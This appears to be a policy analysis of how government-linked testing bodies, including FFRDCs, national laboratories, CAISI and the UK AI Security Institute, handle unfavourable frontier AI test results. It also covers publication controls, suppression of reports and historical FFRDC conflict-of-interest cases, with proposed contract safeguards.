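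Those ministers have their own interests in AI companies. In 2025 the British government signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore, among other things, using their AI in public services. A damaging test result could embarrass a minister who had promoted one of these partnerships. But evidence of serious danger would also help the government argue for stricter rules. In October 2026 it was preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and call for international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

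The two governments have partly opposite preferences, since CAISI's mandate includes resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. If both institutes independently found a model dangerous, their agreement would be more convincing than either result alone.

In September 2026, however, the White House showed it could interrupt the British tests by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from Cairncross's office. An official said the companies were American and the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

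Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that only certain American organizations had access while it coordinated wider access with the government. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice within a month not submitted a model for British testing.

The administration reversed its position in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give Britain early access without going against the White House's wishes. The reversal helps the institute but does not entitle it to access to the next model. Even if the American government does not control a foreign tester's budget or staff, the tester can still lose access because the developers are American.

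### Which of these pressures would reach an FFRDC?

An FFRDC would be better protected from sudden changes in leadership because its director and staff work for the operator. A sponsor can influence the choice of leaders when it selects an operator, but after that it would normally have to act through the contract. The administration's treatment of CAISI's directors would be difficult to repeat at a university laboratory.

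An FFRDC would be more vulnerable to pressure over money. A sponsoring agreement may last five years, but it does not guarantee five years of funding for AI tests. A sponsor could keep the center open and move the testing budget to another subject. A large laboratory could find other work for the testers, which would protect their jobs but not the tests. MITRE, which serves several departments, might find another agency willing to pay for the tests.

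The White House could also influence a center's work through the sponsor, for example by asking the Energy Department to give priority to Chinese models or to leave a particular American developer until later. The laboratory's scientists would still decide how to conduct each test, and the FAR would require them to work with objectivity and independence. But that duty applies to the center and does not prevent the sponsor from choosing which questions the center studies.

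The change to Commerce's integrity policy would matter most for the proposed National AI Laboratory, because Commerce would be its sponsor. The laboratory's operator could ban its own staff from altering findings for political reasons, but the ban would not bind the Commerce officials who received their reports unless the sponsoring agreement also included one. The change does not apply to the Energy or Defense Departments.

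The dispute with Anthropic could cause more trouble at a Defense Department center than at CAISI. The Pentagon restricts defense contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work. If the department asked Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute to test Claude, the center might need an exemption to run the model. Liu's plan relies on centers of this kind, so the department would have to resolve this problem before it could treat Anthropic like other developers. An Energy Department laboratory would not face the same restriction when working for the Energy Department.

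Restrictions on access could affect any American center. The September request favored testing by the US government, so an FFRDC working for a federal agency would probably have kept its access. But the June restrictions on Anthropic included a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, which the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called chaotic. National laboratories employ many scientists who are not American citizens, and a similar ban could exclude some of them from a test at short notice. CAISSI would probably lose fewer people because its staff are mainly federal employees.

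## What happens to an unfavourable test result in each kind of body?

The government sees most unfavorable results and the developer sees many, but the public sees them only if someone with power over the report allows it. No FFRDC, national laboratory or in-government institute has a general duty to publish such a result, and none of them can stop the developer from releasing the model.

Suppose developer A plans to launch a model in 21 days. The testers set a danger threshold of 10 out of 20 hacking tasks before the test, and the model completes 13. The testers want to publish the score, but A would prefer that they did not.

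### An FFRDC working only for its sponsor

The Software Engineering Institute runs the test for the Defense Department, and its only agreement with A is a promise to protect the model. The institute reports the score to the department, which is entitled to full disclosure.

Developer A may not see the score. If the test is part of the process under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, as Senator Budd's office pointed out in June. Outside that process, A's right to see or comment on the result depends on what it negotiated before handing over the model.

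The institute's scientists cannot classify the result themselves. Authorized officials decide what is secret, and contractors apply those decisions to their own documents. Executive Order 13526, which set the classification rules in 2009, bars officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment. But a description of how the model broke into a system could help an attacker, so the department would have a legitimate reason to classify at least part of the report. It would have a harder time justifying secrecy for the bare statement that the model passed the threshold.

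The Defense Department's standard contract clause on disclosure of information bars a contractor from releasing even unclassified material about its work without the contracting officer's written approval, which the contractor should request at least ten business days before release. The clause exempts fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, but a confidential test of an unreleased product would probably not qualify.

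Ten business days is two weeks, so a cooperative department could clear the report a week before A's launch. An uncooperative one could withhold approval without having to accuse the scientists of an error or explain its decision to the public.

### A national laboratory with a CRADA

An Energy Department laboratory gets the same score during joint research with A under a CRADA. A's engineers work alongside the laboratory's scientists, so they probably learn the score the same day. The department might not see it until the laboratory submits its final report, unless the work is classified or the project terms require earlier notice.

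The department's model agreement provides for review before publication. Under the wording laboratories commonly use, each party needs the other's approval to publish, and the other may not withhold it unreasonably or beyond a set period, often 30 days. If A took the full 30 days, the report could not appear until nine days after the launch. That delay would keep the result from the first customers even if A could not successfully dispute it.

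The model terms limit what A can hide. A can protect the trade secrets it brings to the project, such as the design of its AI model. Each party can also mark new results as protected if its own employees produced them, but it needs the other party's agreement if the other party's employees did. If the laboratory's scientists ran the test and recorded the score, A could not make the score secret without the laboratory's consent. The laboratory might still agree, particularly if it hoped for another project.

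The public would learn that the project existed, because the parties must supply an abstract suitable for public release when it begins. The abstract might describe "joint research on evaluating cyber capabilities", but it would not include the score, because it would be written before the test.

The government can also withhold the result. The department's laboratories review their reports for classified and export-controlled information before release. The Atomic Energy Act would treat a result about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone produced it, even if no official had classified it.

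### CAISSI under a voluntary agreement

CAISSI's staff send the score to their managers at NIST and, if other agencies took part, to specialists from those agencies. The staff would normally tell A as well, since one purpose of the agreements is to help companies improve their products.

It is unclear whether A could delay a report. NIST's announcements do not mention whether developers have a right to approve publication or a deadline for their comments. The Commerce Department deleted details about the May 2026 agreements, which has made this harder to check. A developer without a formal veto could still object privately, and CAISI would have to consider whether it would lose early access to the next model by publishing.

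According to NIST, CAISSI also signs CRADAs, including one with the nonprofit OpenMined. If CAISSI tested A's model under a CRADA, it would be subject to the same confidentiality rules in the statute as a national laboratory.

Officials above CAISSI can stop a report without A's help, and did so in June 2026. The Commerce Department has since removed its explicit ban on suppressing scientific findings for political purposes.

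### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute shares the score with A and with the relevant parts of the British government. In a 2024 account of its approach to evaluations, the institute said it would publish some of its results, subject to restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also said that it was not a regulator and that companies would remain responsible for release decisions.

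This policy makes publication a normal part of the institute's work but lets the institute omit any result. A could argue that the score revealed something proprietary, and ministers or security officials could argue that it was sensitive. The policy does not set a deadline for either objection or name an outside body to settle it.

The institute (UK AISI) does publish results about named models. Its Frontier AI Trends Report includes hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models. Both have open weights, so the institute did not need the companies' cooperation. Publishing an unwelcome result about an unreleased American model would be a harder test of its independence.

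| Route | Who sees the score first | Who can comment or delay | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department FFRDC | The sponsor | The sponsor; A only if it negotiated this | The sponsor |
| Laboratory under a CRADA | The laboratory and A | A, usually for a limited period | The department; A for its own trade secrets |
| CAISSI | CAISSI, NIST and probably A | A's formal rights are unclear; Commerce and the White House can delay | Commerce and the White House |
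| UK institute | The institute and probably A | A can object; ministers can delay | The British government |

### Who decides whether to release the model?

In all four cases, A decides how to respond to an unfavourable result. It could launch on schedule, add safeguards first or cancel the release. The tester can only inform A, the government or, if allowed, the public.

The American government has other ways to stop a model, however. In June, the Commerce Department used an export control power to order Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable the models for everyone. According to a letter from five members of the U.S. Senate (2026), the department later described its concern as a narrow jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. The two sides negotiated in private, and the department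 lifted the controls on June 30.

The episode also gives developers a reason to want publication. If a finding can take a product off the market within hours, the company needs to see the evidence and have a chance to answer it. The senators asked the administration what notice a company would receive, whether it could submit technical evidence, and how it could appeal. They also asked whether independent experts could help set the benchmarks. A published report would let those experts check whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify a ban.

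### Which results has CAISI published?

CAISI's published reports on particular models are mostly about Chinese ones. It could download most of these models and test them without asking anyone.

| Published | Model | How the testers got access |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the UK institute | Anthropic provided it before release |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1, with the UK institute | OpenAI provided it before release |
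| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | Open weights |
| Late 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Open weights |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open weights |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Open weights |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Before Moonshot released the weights |
| September 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Open weights |

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it had left most of its results unpublished even before the White House intervened. The two reports from 2024 show that developers will sometimes cooperate with a test whose results become public, but not what would have happened if either company had objected.

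Results for American models also appear in reports about Chinese ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack:

- Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent.
- Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 percent.
- GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent.

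CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. It tested versions of the three American models that had some safeguards disabled, which the public cannot get. OpenAI and Anthropic must therefore have cooperated with the tests, although it is not clear whether they approved publishing their scores.

The comparison also changes how the scores look. A model that is better at building attacks is more dangerous, so Mythos Preview's 57.2 percent might have been a warning in a report on that model alone, but in a report on a Chinese rival it is evidence of an American lead. CAISI's numbers may be correct, but the report would still leave readers with a more favorable impression of the American companies.

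Less than a week later, the two governments' institutes grouped the American models together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5. The report does not name those models, perhaps only because it is short and preliminary, so a customer could not use it to tell which American product was riskier.

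### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In June 2026, administration officials directed CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources, identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

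The officials worried that people might misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a weaker reason to withhold every report. CAISI could publish a model's rating and keep the method of attack secret.

The halt was only partial, as CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. In September it described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cited this finding alongside Anthropic's own tests of the model. The center has also kept publishing guidance, including NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which concerns the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

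As far as the public record shows, CAISSI has stopped publishing reports devoted to American models. A Chinese developer can expect CAISSI to publish its failures, while an American developer that fails the same test may only have to discuss the result in private. If the aim were to protect the public from dangerous details, the administration would have as much reason to withhold them for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

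Some findings about Chinese models have also stopped appearing. NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 covers general ability, hacking, resistance to attacks and safeguards, but has no section on propaganda. The omission is surprising because the administration told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study this subject and publish evaluations where appropriate.

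### What did Congress ask?

Senator Budd, a Republican, objected within weeks of the halt. In his June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, he supported giving the NSA a larger role but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and American businesses.

In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and removed documents about its testing agreements. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and requested answers by September 1.

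The letters put political pressure on the administration but did not restore the reports. ABC News reported that, by November, critics feared officials might also alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. The administration has restricted publication, but there is no public evidence that it changed a score.

### The unpublished testing framework

As of September 10, 2026, the White House had also not released the voluntary framework for testing models that it finalized in August, according to CBS News. Outsiders therefore could not tell what counts as a failed test, who receives the result or whether a company can dispute it.

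*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes the administration and technology companies working together on secret safety measures. The companies appear to know more about these measures than outsiders do. They need to know the rules they have agreed to follow, but the secrecy puts independent scientists and smaller developers at a disadvantage.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government first released 132 pages with nearly all the substance blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office's director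 helped to halt CAISI's reports.

### Has a sponsor withheld unwelcome work by an FFRDC?

Yes, although the best-documented cases ended in delay or limited release, not permanent secrecy.

RAND's Arroyo Center completed a study for the Army in 2005 on the planning for postwar Iraq. The study criticized the White House, the Defense Department and other agencies. *The New York Times* reported in February 2008 that the Army had declined to publish it, even though RAND had prepared an unclassified version. RAND released a volume on the subject, *After Saddam*, later that year.

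Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses examined captured Iraqi documents for the military and found no direct operational link between Saddam Hussein's government and al-Qaeda. The finding was awkward for officials who had suggested there was one. In March 2008 the Pentagon canceled plans to put the report online and brief journalists on it. It still mailed copies to people who asked, and others soon posted the report on the internet.

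The Energy Department was slower to release a study by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The laboratory found that stronger connections between the eastern and western power grids would save money and help replace coal. Peter Fairley reported in *The Atlantic* in 2020 that political appointees had held back the results since 2018. The laboratory posted a paper on the study a few months after the article.

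All three centers did the research honestly, which is some evidence for the FFRDC model. Employment outside government protected the scientists' conclusions but did not give them control over publication. Similar delays would do more damage in AI testing. A study of the power grid may still be useful after two years, but by then an AI developer will probably have replaced its model several times.

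### Can the public demand the result?

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request records from a federal agency. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. CAISI's test report clearly qualifies, as does a report that an FFRDC has delivered to its sponsor.

The rules are more complicated for papers that stay with an FFRDC's operator, because the operator is a private organization rather than an agency. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that research data belonging to a federal grant recipient were not agency records if the agency had never obtained them. Congress later extended the Freedom of Information Act to records that a contractor keeps on an agency's behalf. The Energy Department's rules go further, covering records in its laboratory operators'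 files if the contract makes them government property. Someone who wanted the full test logs from a Defense Department center might have to show that the center was keeping them for the department.

Several exemptions could then defeat the request:

- **Classified information.** The agency can withhold anything properly classified, including the hacking benchmarks under Executive Order 14409.
- **Internal advice.** The agency can withhold drafts and recommendations that officials used to reach a decision.
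- **Trade secrets and confidential business information.** The agency can withhold what a company supplied and keeps private. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped an older requirement to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.
- **Protected CRADA results.** The CRADA statute has its own exemption, which can last for years.

The business exemption would protect A's model weights and technical documents. It would be less useful for hiding the score, because it covers information obtained from a company and CAISSI produced the score itself. A might argue that the score revealed a secret about the model's design, but a single figure of 13 out of 20 would reveal very little.

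Company A would get a chance to make that argument, because agencies generally must notify a company before releasing information it has marked confidential, and the company can sue to block the release. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority can also face criminal penalties, so CAISI's staff have a personal reason to be cautious. That criminal statute does not generally apply to FFRDC staff, although their contracts impose similar duties.

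Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers the UK institute because it is part of a government department. The department can withhold information that A supplied in confidence, and it can withhold information to protect A's commercial interests unless the public interest in disclosure is greater. The Act also has exemptions for national security.

Neither law would help A's first customers. American and British agencies normally have 20 working days, or four weeks, to respond. Someone who requested the score on the day of the test would get an answer a week after the launch, even if the agency met its deadline and released everything.

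### Whose objection is most likely to stop publication?

A developer has the most influence over a laboratory that tests its model under a CRADA. The developer can review the draft, delay its publication until after the launch and decline to renew the project. CAISSI and the UK institute are less exposed to this influence because they do not need the developer's money, but both have to consider whether they will get access to its next model. An FFRDC working only for its sponsor is the least exposed, unless the developer obtained a right of review in return for access.

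That FFRDC is also the most exposed to government suppression. A Defense Department center normally needs approval for each report, so the department can suppress a result by doing nothing. The White House had to give an order to silence CAISI, and the order soon became news and led to questions from both parties in Congress. But CAISI is almost as exposed, because one order stopped a whole category of reports. The UK institute is less exposed than either because its stated practice is to publish some results, though British ministers could still withhold a particular one.

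A sponsor could remove much of the FFRDC's disadvantage by writing a contract that lets the center publish a short rating after 14 days unless a named official classifies it or gives written reasons for a delay. During those 14 days, the developer could correct errors and identify trade secrets but could not veto the rating. In the example, the public would then learn a week before the launch that A's model had crossed the danger threshold.

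## How were past conflicts at FFRDCs handled, and what would the same remedies mean for AI testing?

Sponsors and investigators have handled past conflicts by moving work to a new organization, tightening disclosure rules or recovering misspent money. They usually acted only after Congress, journalists or auditors drew attention to the problem. A sponsor could prevent some conflicts by writing these remedies into an AI testing center's contract, but it would then have fewer operators and testers to choose from.

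### Ramo-Wooldridge and the Aerospace Corporation

In 1954 the Air Force urgently wanted ballistic missiles, but neither it nor industry had the expertise to manage such a program, according to a declassified National Reconnaissance Office document. The Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, a young private company, recruited scientists and engineers from universities, industry and research laboratories to direct the technical work.

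The job gave Ramo-Wooldridge influence over what other companies built, so the Air Force barred it from making missile hardware for profit. The ban did not affect the company's financing. Most of its money came from Thompson Products, which made missile components and could gain if Ramo-Wooldridge's technical decisions favored those components. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* quotes a House subcommittee's view that Thompson "was clearly interested in Ramo-Wooldridge's commercial potential".

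The two companies merged in 1958, and the missile experts became a subsidiary called Space Technology Laboratories. In 1959 the House committee acknowledged that the early missile program had succeeded, but it was concerned about the company's incentives and said the subsidiary would have to become a nonprofit to keep working for the Air Force. A new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, took over much of the work in 1960 and is now an FFRDC.

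The Air Force had already used the same remedy in 1948 for Project RAND, which began inside Douglas Aircraft, a major military supplier. Because of concern about conflicts, the Air Force arranged, with Douglas's consent, to move the project and its staff to a new nonprofit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Tech Trailblazers*.

MITRE went through a similar separation in 1996. The Defense Department rejected its plan for an affiliate that would do commercial work, so MITRE's board decided to move that work to a new corporation with its own trustees and officers. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) explains that the two corporations could not give each other subcontracts. The ban was meant to stop the new corporation from using MITRE's defense staff or what those staff had learned.

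An FFRDC operator without a commercial parent can still have commercial ambitions. In 1995 Aerospace proposed an affiliate for work outside its FFRDC, and the Air Force was very reluctant to support it because it might look like a conflict of interest. GAO also found that Aerospace and MITRE had spent contract fees on entertainment and on company officers' personal expenses.

### The president of IDA and the F-22

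In 2006 Dennis Blair, a retired admiral, was president of IDA and sat on the board of EDO, which made missile launchers for the F-22 fighter. That May, IDA completed a study of the Air Force's plan to buy 60 F-22s under one multiyear contract instead of annual ones. The law allowed such a contract only if it would save a substantial amount. To show that it would, the Air Force relied entirely on IDA's analysis, which estimated savings of about $225 million.

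*The Washington Post* reported Blair's ties to EDO on July 25. He owned 1,787 EDO shares and 30,000 stock options, according to *Preying On The Taxpayer*, a report on the aircraft by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. At a hearing that day, Senator John Warner, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said it was up to the Pentagon to "clean up" the situation (Government Executive, *Senator concerned contracting report may have been tainted*, 2006).

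Blair left EDO's board on July 31, gave away his shares in August and resigned from IDA in September. Warner and two other senators had asked for an investigation. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006) concluded that Blair had broken IDA's rules by not staying out of its F-22 work, but that this had not affected the results. He had joined review meetings for an earlier F-22 cost study, whose data and models IDA's analysts reused in the 2006 study.

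Much of the evidence came from Blair and people who had worked for him, although all six analysts interviewed agreed that he had not influenced the figures. The department had decided on the multiyear purchase in December 2005, a month before it commissioned the study, so the conflict, though real, probably did not change what the Air Force bought.

IDA already knew about Blair's tie to EDO, which he had listed on his disclosure form every year since 2003. He and the committee that chose him as president had agreed that he would stay out of studies concerning the company. When the F-22 work arrived, he decided without consulting anyone at IDA that he could take part. One of his reasons was EDO's small share of the program, which the inspector general put at less than half of 1 percent of the cost.

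IDA's general counsel summarized the trustees' disclosure forms for two people, the chairman of the board and Blair himself, who was IDA's president.

The forms also did not show a second connection. Blair sat on the board of Tyco, a large industrial company, and learned only after the news story that Tyco made small electronic parts for the F-22. An AI testing center could have a similar problem if a trustee sat on the board of a cloud company without knowing that the company received a share of a developer's revenue.

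The case led to a wider reform. In January 2007 the Defense Department updated its conflict policy for all its FFRDCs, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (2008). The policy requires operators to have rules on gifts, outside activities and financial interests. It also requires staff who could materially influence findings that affect outside interests to file financial statements every year. A Defense Department center that tested AI would therefore have more protection than Part 35 alone provides. But the policy still depends on operators to apply it, and IDA had failed to apply its existing rules.

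### Sandia's campaign for its own contract

Sandia Corporation, a Lockheed Martin subsidiary, ran Sandia National Laboratories under a contract worth about $2.4 billion a year. In 2009 the company formed a team to win an extension without competition. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Attempts by Sandia National Laboratories to Influence Congress and Federal Officials* (2014) describes a plan to "campaign aggressively" in the administration and Congress. The team listed people who could influence the decision, hired consultants and met officials. If the plan failed, the team intended to help Lockheed win a competition, partly by trying to influence the criteria for judging bids.

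An inspection of consulting contracts at several Energy Department sites prompted Sandia's federal field office to look at the laboratory's records. In March 2013 the office alleged that Sandia had improperly tried to influence the extension. The sponsor caught this conflict, but only after an auditor's prompting and about four years after the campaign began. A Sandia official had written in a 2010 email that the laboratory used operating funds "in the same way" to secure extensions in 1998 and 2003.

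Sandia argued that the FAR's policy on FFRDCs allowed it to prepare evidence that it was meeting the government's needs and deserved another five years. The argument has some merit, because a sponsor must review a center before renewing its agreement and needs information from the operator. But Sandia's lawyer had warned in 2004 that nobody could tolerate "even the suspicion" that the laboratory was helping Lockheed compete at the government's expense.

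In August 2015 Sandia Corporation agreed to pay $4,790,042 without admitting liability, according to the Department of Justice's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015). The government had alleged violations of the Byrd Amendment, which bans lobbying with federal funds, and the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the government. Most of the contract's value went on running the laboratory, so the operator's fee is a better measure of the penalty. GAO reported that the company earned about $23.2 million in fees in fiscal 2007:

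$4.79 million ÷ $23.2 million = 21 percent

The settlement therefore cost the company roughly a fifth of one year's fees. In March 2014, a year after the field office made its allegation, the Energy Department announced a two-year extension of the company's contract without competition, with an option for a third year, while it prepared to seek bids. The company ran the laboratory until April 30, 2017, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit Coverage of Cost Allowability for Sandia Corporation* (2019).

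The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General issued its full findings on the case as a restricted report in November 2014 but did not post a public version until July 2015, according to its *Special Inquiry* (2015). E&E News obtained the report through a Freedom of Information Act request.

The Sandia case concerned the operator's efforts to extend its contract. Nobody accused the lab's scientists of biasing their research, but an operator that worked this hard to keep its contract might also hesitate to publish an AI test result that embarrassed its sponsor.

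### How well have sponsors checked their centers?

Auditors have repeatedly found that sponsors relied on operators to watch for conflicts. In the earliest detailed review covered here, *Contracting Practices for the Use and Operations of DoD-Sponsored Federally Funded Research* (1994), the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that contracting officers did not thoroughly consider possible conflicts in the work they gave the department's ten centers. The office called the controls materially weak.

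Sponsors had also not sufficiently justified using an FFRDC for 223 of the 229 projects in the audit (97 percent). The auditors deliberately picked some projects that looked suitable for other contractors, so that percentage can't be applied to all FFRDC work. The finding still suggests that a sponsor might assign an AI test to a center out of habit, without asking who else could do it or whether the center had a conflict.

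An FFRDC employee on loan to a Defense Department research agency was responsible for directing another FFRDC's work. The inspector general recommended banning such placements.

GAO found that every operator had an approved conflict policy for its board and that all trustees had disclosed their affiliations. But the contracting officers for nine of the ten centers did not personally know what those affiliations were. In fiscal 1993, the 141 trustees had ties to 447 private firms, 126 universities, and 91 federal or military organizations. Fifty-one of the ties to firms involved the department's 100 largest contractors. Many of these ties were probably harmless, but an official who had not read the disclosures could not tell which ones mattered.

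Safeguards against conflicts of interest also varied between sponsors. The Navy's agreements with the Center for Naval Analyses required annual conflict statements from every employee, while the Defense Department's agreement with MITRE contained only a general promise to avoid conflicts. The department considered the risk of bias low and saw little need for common rules.

By 2008 the Defense and Energy Departments had specific policies on employees' conflicts of interest, but GAO found that the Departments of Homeland Security and Health and Human Services did not. At the Health and Human Services cancer laboratory, about 20 percent of employees had to report activities that might conflict with the interests of the company that ran it, and most of the others decided for themselves whether to report. Both departments agreed to revise their policies. GAO also recommended a forum where sponsors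 could share good practices, and the Defense Department held one in December 2012, according to a GAO follow-up.

GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) examined how the Defense Department evaluates its centers. Each center's sponsor assesses it every year, but the central office that oversees all ten could not be sure of seeing the results. Some sponsors had resisted the office's requests for other information, such as spending on individual projects. Unless sponsors shared information voluntarily, the office might get a full review only once every five years.

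GAO's 2022 study was about performance, not conflicts of interest, and the department agreed to fix the gap. But if an AI developer complained about one center, the central office might still have to ask that center's sponsor for the facts. The sponsor would have chosen the center and paid for the test, so it would have reason to defend both.

### Can outsiders enforce the rules?

Outsiders can expose a conflict but usually cannot make a sponsor act on it. A sponsoring agreement is between the agency and the operator, so a developer that suspected bias would probably have no right to sue under it. The developer could not normally file a bid protest with GAO either, because a safety test involves no competition for a contract.

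The developer could complain to the agency's inspector general, Congress or the press. This worked in the IDA case because Blair's ties were easy to document. EDO was publicly traded, so it had to report its directors' holdings to securities regulators. Privately held developers make no comparable filings, so a reporter would find it much harder to discover that an FFRDC trustee owned a stake in one.

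The False Claims Act has long let private people with evidence of fraud sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. An employee might use it if an operator, to get paid, falsely certified that it had no conflicts. It would be much less useful against an operator that disclosed a conflict that the sponsor chose to ignore.

Inspectors general are more independent of an FFRDC's sponsor than a contracting officer is, but the president can remove them. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. Inspectors general may therefore be least reliable when the White House has an interest in the result of an AI test.

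### Possible clauses for an AI testing center

A sponsor could write the lessons of these cases into its sponsoring agreement without waiting for new regulations.

| Problem in an earlier case | Possible clause |
|---|---|
| Ramo-Wooldridge's owner made missile parts | While the center tests a developer's models, and for a year afterwards, the parent may not advise the developer, resell its products or invest in it |
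| The hardware ban did not cover Ramo-Wooldridge's financing | The center may not accept money, discounts or free model use from a developer it tests, except access needed for the test |
| IDA's president judged his own conflict | Trustees, executives and testers disclose outside posts and shareholdings before each test, and an official at the sponsor decides who must stay out |
| An employee on loan from one FFRDC directed another | Staff wait a year before testing a former employer, or before working on evaluations for a developer they have tested |
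| The Sandia findings stayed restricted for eight months | The sponsor publishes each conflict waiver within 30 days and tells the affected developers before the test |

#### Excluding the parent from developers' business

The exclusion would mainly limit the choice of operator. In 1996 IDA was the only one of the eight organizations running Defense Department centers that did no work outside its FFRDCs. Outside work made up about 32 percent of RAND's total effort. A university might refuse to run the center if its computer scientists had to give up developers' research grants.

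IDA might find the clause easiest to accept, and its Center for Communications and Computing is one of the four that Liu suggests as assessors. However, GAO lists the NSA's research directorate as that center's primary sponsor. Liu wants an outside body to check the NSA's judgment, but this center depends on the NSA for sponsorship, a problem that having a parent with no commercial business would not solve.

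The sponsor could instead create a new nonprofit with no other business, as the Air Force did with Aerospace, but this would take time. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, an agency must publish a notice at least 90 days before it issues the contract for a new center. The Defense Department must also report to Congress and wait 60 days before it spends money on running one. The new organization would then have to hire experts and build secure facilities. The Federation of American Scientists argues that its plan is affordable because existing centers already have both. A strict exclusion could therefore remove one of the plan's main advantages.

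A narrower clause would keep more candidates eligible. It could let the parent buy a developer's products at the normal price and hold shares in the developer through diversified funds, while banning resale, consulting and direct investments. It could also let a university accept small grants for unrelated research that it reports to the sponsor.

#### Refusing money and credits

A ban on developers' support would require the sponsor to buy the model use that testers now get free. The ban should cover the testing group and the managers who approve its reports. Extending it to a whole Energy Department laboratory would disrupt scientific projects that the department encourages.

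The exception for access is necessary because the center cannot buy a model that the developer has not released. A developer should be able to provide the model, the computing to run it and some engineers' help without charge. The center would have to record what it received and give up the free access when the test ended, because its staff could otherwise keep using the model as a free coding assistant.

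The clause would leave testers with less practice unless the sponsor also bought them ordinary year-round subscriptions to several developers' models.

#### Disclosing board seats and shares

IDA's experience suggests that an annual form is not enough. The center should ask trustees again each time it receives a test, because they may have joined a board or bought shares since the last form. It should also compare their answers with a list of the developer's main investors, suppliers and commercial partners. A comparison like this might have caught Blair's connection to Tyco.

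Someone who does not work for the center's president should decide who stays out. That could be a contracting officer, with help from the agency's ethics lawyers. The official would have to read the forms, which most contracting officers in the 1994 audit apparently had not done.

The main drawback would be in hiring, because some recruits would not want to give the government a list of their shares and advisory posts. Trustees should be easier to keep than testers, since a board can usually hold a discussion without one member. If the center's president had a conflict, a deputy could supervise the test and report directly to the sponsor.

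#### Waiting periods

A waiting period would discourage a tester from being lenient in the hope of a job, but it could also discourage people from joining the center. The sponsor could pay departing staff while they wait. Suppose eight of a center's 40 testers leave for frontier developers each year, and each receives $150,000 for a six-month wait:

8 × $150,000 = $1.2 million a year

That would be roughly 2 to 6 percent of the annual budget Liu suggests for the program after its first year. A full year would cost twice as much, so the sponsor might reserve the full year for people who led a test and use six months for everyone else.

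The sponsor would also have to consider state employment law. California, where Lawrence Livermore is, generally voids agreements that stop people from taking another job. A laboratory there might have to use a paid notice period, during which the tester stayed on its staff but had no access to new models.

The waiting period for people who come from a developer need cover only that company's models. A former OpenAI engineer could spend the first year testing Google's models, if they had sold any OpenAI shares. The center would lose some useful knowledge of OpenAI's systems, but the engineer could still answer colleagues' factual questions without scoring the test.

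#### Publishing waivers

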